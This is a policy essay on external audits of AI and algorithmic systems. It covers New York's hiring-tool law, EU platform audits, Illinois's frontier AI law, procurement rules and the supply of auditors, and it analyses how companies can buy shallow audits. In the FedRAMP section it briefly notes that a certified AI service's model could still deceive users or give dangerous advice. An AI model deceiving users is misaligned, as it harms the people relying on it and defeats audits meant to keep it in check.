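When insurers, customers and courts don't give a developer enough reason to buy an audit, a government can require one. To have much effect, the requirement needs a standard for what the auditor must examine and someone to catch companies that buy a poor audit or none at all.

Suppose a law requires an annual audit but doesn't say how thorough it must be. Developers can choose between a $50,000 review of their documents and a $1 million examination of their models and records, and most will choose the review. If the law then requires the examination, a developer can still save $950,000 by passing off a document review as the full examination. If the regulator catches this one time in five, the fine would have to be more than $4.75 million to make it unprofitable.

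### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool favors candidates from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

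In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for information from 391 employers as if applying for jobs. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The employers that posted no audit weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used these tools, and some may have sent their notices by email. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, and employers judge this for themselves. Two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. The share of covered employers that posted an audit would be 90% if the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, but only 6% if it covered 300. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance."

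Employers also have a reason not to disclose audit results. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, but an audit that suggests discrimination could help plaintiffs win much more. Some employers avoided AI hiring tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That is a good result only if the tools were less fair than the managers who made the decisions instead.

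The audits that employers did publish often revealed little. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analyzed all 116 they could find up to November 2024. Of these audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the earlier example also assessed 50 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's ratio would be 0.53 instead of 0.8. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Using the same method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might really have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

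About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. Some of the test data consisted of randomly generated scores, which can't show how the tool treats anyone. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published case of it failing a tool. The law allowed most of the weaknesses they identified, so stricter enforcement wouldn't fix them.

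Enforcement was weak too. New York's state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The city department responsible had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department relied on complaints from the public, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

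If an employer has a one-in-17 chance of getting caught when the city checks its audit, its expected penalty is about $32,000, even with the maximum fine for a year. The city has since agreed to make most of the changes the comptroller recommended, so the chance of getting caught may now be higher.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is clearer than New York's law about who needs an audit. Its audit requirement applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission names them. Each must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. Almost all have done so, but Temu and one pornography site had not published their reports by December 2025.

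The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* reports that FTI Consulting audited X and that Holistic AI, a specialist in auditing algorithms, audited Wikipedia.

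KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two years. In the second, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, but auditors were usually positive about individual obligations:

| Auditor's opinion on an obligation | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive, with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

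KPMG describes this as a steady improvement. But it audits some of these platforms, and its percentages exclude obligations on which the auditor gave no opinion. Suppose an auditor gives 90 positive and 10 negative opinions one year, then declines the next year to judge five of the obligations that the platform had failed. The negative share falls from 10% to about 5%, although the platform hasn't changed anything.

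In the first year of audits, X's auditor, FTI, was the only one to give negative opinions on how a platform assessed and reduced risks to society, such as risks to elections and public health. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired BDO for the second year. BDO withheld its opinion wherever the European Commission was already investigating X. That is the policy of an industry group to which BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong. The group argues that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear publishing an opinion that the Commission later contradicts.

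Under the policy, EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, according to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). He finds nothing in the law that permits these omissions, and argues that an independent audit is especially useful where a regulator already suspects a violation.

Holznagel also criticizes the audits for lacking depth. EY and Meta, Facebook's owner, agreed that EY wouldn't interpret the law, so EY often used Meta's own definitions of vague terms. For example, when the law required Facebook to act in a "timely" way, Meta defined this as within 72 hours. Auditors mostly checked whether platforms had a procedure for assessing risks, not whether the platforms had identified the right risks. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated that they gave no assurance about the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, which are a major source of the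 risks the law is meant to reduce.

Auditors can also reach the same favorable conclusion by different methods. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors checked eight platforms' rules for labeling influencers' advertisements. The auditors interpreted the obligation differently and tested it with varying rigor, but all eight platforms passed.

Terzis, Veale and Gaumann anticipated these problems in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), warning that traditional auditors would turn ambitious methods into standard procedures, or dilute them through subcontracts and tight deadlines. The law has independence rules, including a ban on fees that depend on the result, but it lets the platform choose its auditor.

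The audits have still made some new information public, including many of the platforms' internal definitions. FTI's first report on X also shows that an auditor can do more under the same law. The standard may become clearer as the Commission explains what it expects. In July 2025 it published guidelines on protecting children, under which platforms can't rely only on users' stated ages. The guidelines aren't binding. Auditors can use them as a benchmark, but Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* says it is uncertain how far auditors will apply them.

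The DSA also allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide revenue. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, after its own two-year investigation. The threat of such fines gives platforms a reason to obey the law, but not necessarily to hire a demanding auditor.

### Illinois, the European code and the White House accord

Three newer sets of rules apply to the developers of the most advanced AI models.

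| | Illinois law | EU code of practice | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Compulsory | Voluntary, but signing helps a developer comply with EU law | Voluntary |
| Outside check | Annual audit from 2028 | Evaluation of models that could cause large-scale harm | An external auditor, hired by December 31, 2026 |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the underlying law | None |

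Illinois's SB 315 applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that an auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

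The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate, would give auditors access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The developer could require them to read the documents on its premises and limit their note-taking. It could pay them, but the payment couldn't depend on the result. Auditors would have to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and a lead auditor would have to sign the report.

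These are better terms than most evaluators have had until now, but the standard for the audit is weak. The law requires a developer to publish and follow a plan that covers topics such as dangerous abilities and the security of its models. The developer still decides which abilities count as dangerous and what to do about them. If its plan is to add safeguards only once a model can design a new virus without any help, an auditor could find that it fully complied. EY's use of Meta's definitions had the same drawback.

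The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards," which exist for company accounts but hardly for AI safety. An auditor could therefore satisfy the law by carefully checking documents and interviewing managers, without testing a model.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. In the earlier example, a developer saved $950,000 by buying a superficial audit. A $3 million fine would make that unprofitable if the chance of getting caught were above 32%. With the $1 million limit for a first violation, the chance would have to be above 95%. The attorney general may also find it hard to recognize a superficial audit, because the developer sends the state a redacted copy of the report. The fines are probably large enough to make developers hire an auditor, because a missing report is easy to notice, but too small to make them hire a good one.

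The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific about testing. It helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires them to evaluate their most capable models but doesn't require outside evaluators. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models as well. The code also calls for giving evaluators free access to models after release so they can look for new risks.

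A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release, but it also gives a developer less reason to help end the shortage. A developer could offer a low fee and an inconvenient schedule and then report that no suitable evaluator had applied, so the Commission would have to check whether the search was serious.

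The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is the vaguest of the three. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it, and on December 3 the White House announced dates for the accord's commitments. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026."

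Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Desai, whose firm sells such audits, adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could have its safety controls audited by the firm that designed them. Companies must hire an auditor by the end of December, but their minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so an auditor could start work before the company has decided what the auditor should check.

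Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators when the White House set these dates, so they may be able to keep the promise without adding any oversight. The accord could add more oversight at companies that have had few outside checks, but they too would meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the auditor then did very little.

### What a buyer can demand

A government can also get more oversight as a customer, by refusing to buy from a developer that hasn't had a good audit. It doesn't need a new regulator to do this.

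In the original audit example, a developer left alone buys 4 units of auditing and gains 4. If a customer insisted on 36 units, the developer would lose 12 on the audit, so it would agree only if the contract earned it more than 16 in profit, enough to cover the loss and the 4 it would otherwise have gained. If the customer insisted on the efficient level of 100 units, the contract would have to earn the developer more than 64. A buyer can therefore get a deep audit if its business is valuable enough, but small buyers usually can't. Even a government may have limited influence over a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere.

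A government contract can also keep the developer from choosing its own auditor. The agency could select the auditor, pay it from the contract's budget and require the developer to give it access. If the agency required only "an independent audit," the developer would have the same reason to look for a lenient auditor as under a badly written law.

Other buyers can then use the results. Suppose a thorough assessment costs $1 million and 30 hospitals would each pay $50,000 to see it. Together they value it at $1.5 million, but no hospital would pay for it alone. If a government health agency pays the $1 million and lets the hospitals read the report, all of them benefit. If each hospital contributes $20,000, the agency recovers $600,000.

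A regular buyer also gives auditors a reason to train staff. Suppose training a specialist costs $300,000, and each audit the specialist does brings in $50,000 of profit. The firm recovers its money only after six audits. It won't train someone for a single contract that needs two audits, but it probably will for a five-year program that needs two a year.

The best evidence that government purchasing can spread a private standard comes from green building. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government green procurement spillovers*, studied California cities that required their own new public buildings to meet LEED, a private environmental standard. They compared these cities with similar ones that had no such policy, before and after the policies began. Private developers registered more LEED projects in the cities with a policy, although the policies didn't apply to them. More local architects,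 engineers and builders also became accredited in LEED.

Simcoe and Toffel attribute this to a coordination problem. Developers don't plan green buildings if few local professionals know how to design them, and professionals don't learn how if nobody is planning any. A city can solve this by guaranteeing some of the work. Residents of cities that choose green policies may want green buildings anyway, so the researchers matched these cities with similar ones and used further statistical methods to separate the policy's effect from local tastes.

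The same deadlock probably affects AI auditing, but the parallel is imperfect. Accredited LEED professionals mostly help to design and document buildings, so the study is about suppliers of expertise, not independent auditors. LEED was also a settled standard that professionals could learn for an exam. If a government required AI audits before anyone had agreed on good methods, it could quickly create many people trained to do poor audits.

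### Cloud security and the rules for buying AI

The American government already buys cloud computing this way, through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011. A cloud company that wants federal customers usually hires an accredited outside assessor to test its security against a government list of requirements. A service that handles moderately sensitive information must meet about 320 of them. Officials review the evidence before they authorize the service, and the company must then report regularly on new weaknesses and be reassessed each year.

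This produces deeper oversight than most of the mandates do. The government writes the standard, officials who will depend on the service read the evidence, and monitoring continues after the first assessment. Since 2022, agencies have also had a legal duty to presume that an existing authorization is good enough for them, so they don't each need to commission an assessment of the same service.

The company still chooses and pays its assessor, so the auditee-pays problem remains. Government review should reduce it, but only if the reviewers have the time and skill to question a favorable report. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office reported that 15 of the 24 large agencies it surveyed had sometimes broken the rules by using cloud services without going through the program. The process is also slow and expensive, which favors large companies.

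FedRAMP tests whether outsiders can steal or alter the government's data. An AI service could pass all 320 requirements even if its model deceives users, gives dangerous advice or can help someone make a weapon.

Federal rules for buying AI are much less demanding. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test AI before using it for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, and to write contracts that let them keep monitoring it. The rules also call for an independent review, but the reviewer can be an agency employee who didn't work on the system. In December 2025 the office told agencies to get basic documents from language model sellers, such as a summary of the model's risks and limits. None of these rules generally requires a developer to hire an outside auditor.

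An agency that tests a system in its own office can find out whether the system works for its staff, but it probably won't learn much about how the developer trained the model or whether the developer's internal monitoring works. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with especially strong ones for health and defense. An agency could start by asking for the second of their four levels of assurance, in which auditors see more private information than at the first level and examine the company as a whole.

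That would benefit people outside the government too. A developer can't easily run one safety team for federal customers and another for everyone else, so an audit of its safety team would cover both groups. But if the developer supplied the government with a special version of a model, an audit of that version might reveal little about the one the public uses.

### Reports that private buyers ask for

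Private buyers have already made one kind of audit almost compulsory. Large companies often won't buy software from a vendor without a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines how the vendor protects data. No law generally requires these reports, and a startup may pay for one mainly to win large customers.

A Type 1 report covers whether a vendor's controls are well designed on a particular day. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. Suppose a vendor has a rule that former employees lose access to its systems within 24 hours. For a Type 1 report, the auditor could read the rule and check how the system is set up. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would also check when each person in a sample of former employees lost access. Buyers that insist on a Type 2 report therefore get a deeper audit.

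But the vendor chooses the auditor and writes many of its own controls, within general criteria set by the accounting profession. It also decides whether the report covers anything beyond security, such as privacy. Buyers who only check that a report exists won't notice if the vendor has left out the system they plan to use. The reports are usually confidential, so the public learns little from them.

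AIUC-1, the certification for AI agents, suits systems that change often because it repeats its tests every quarter. If a vendor introduces a fault the day after its annual audit, quarterly tests could find it within three months, while the next audit is a year away. The combined package that Desai describes makes it easy for customers who already ask for SOC 2 to ask for AIUC-1 too.

Buyers will mostly use AIUC-1 to protect themselves, so private purchasing can produce thorough tests of ordinary failures. But government buyers would have to add the tests that mostly protect third parties.

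### Depth and the supply of auditors

Mandates are good at increasing the number of audits when it is clear who needs one. Nearly every platform under the DSA has published a report, but in New York nobody can tell how many employers should have published one. How thorough an audit is depends more on whether the auditor has to use criteria the company didn't write, and whether someone competent checks the auditor's work. Illinois could improve its law on both points without requiring more audits. It could specify some of the dangerous abilities that every developer must test for, and let a technical agency read the full reports and repeat part of the auditor's work.

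Purchasing makes audits deeper when buyers understand what they are asking for and would suffer if the audit were wrong. Purchasing rules are also easier to change than laws, because an agency that discovers an audit missed something important can ask for a better one in its next contract. But a developer can avoid a purchasing rule by giving up the sale, so the developers with the most to hide may be the least affected. A mandate is better for risks that no developer should be free to impose on the public.

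Auditors' capacity limits what mandates and government purchasing can achieve. Apollo's work at OpenAI takes six people four months. If all six companies that signed the accord wanted an assessment of that size at the same time, they would need 36 people. That isn't many, but they would have to understand advanced models, be free of conflicts of interest and pass each company's security checks. The White House announced its deadline four weeks in advance, so a developer that spent 20 business days searching for an auditor, as the European code suggests, would have had no time left to negotiate a contract.

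The companies can probably still meet the deadline, because a large accounting or consulting firm can sign a contract quickly. Those firms dominated the first DSA audits for a similar reason, and many of those audits were shallow. Publishing each auditor's scope, access and completion date by December 31 would be more useful than rushing the work.

Illinois's deadline is more realistic. If ten developers qualify and each audit takes two years of one person's work, the audits would require about 20 full-time specialists in 2028. Existing evaluators could train that many people if they were confident the work would continue. In the senate's version of the bill, an auditor can also meet the expertise requirement by hiring contractors, so an accounting firm could check a developer's records while a specialist evaluator tested its models.

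Demand could grow much faster than Illinois alone implies. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have required assessments every six months, which would double the work for the same ten developers if each assessment were as thorough. Kalkar and colleagues also want independent checks of high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and these uses far outnumber frontier developers. If there were 1,000 such systems and each took three months of work, auditors would need another 250 full-time staff. If governments can't find that many qualified people, they would do better to start with the most dangerous systems than to require a quick check of every system.
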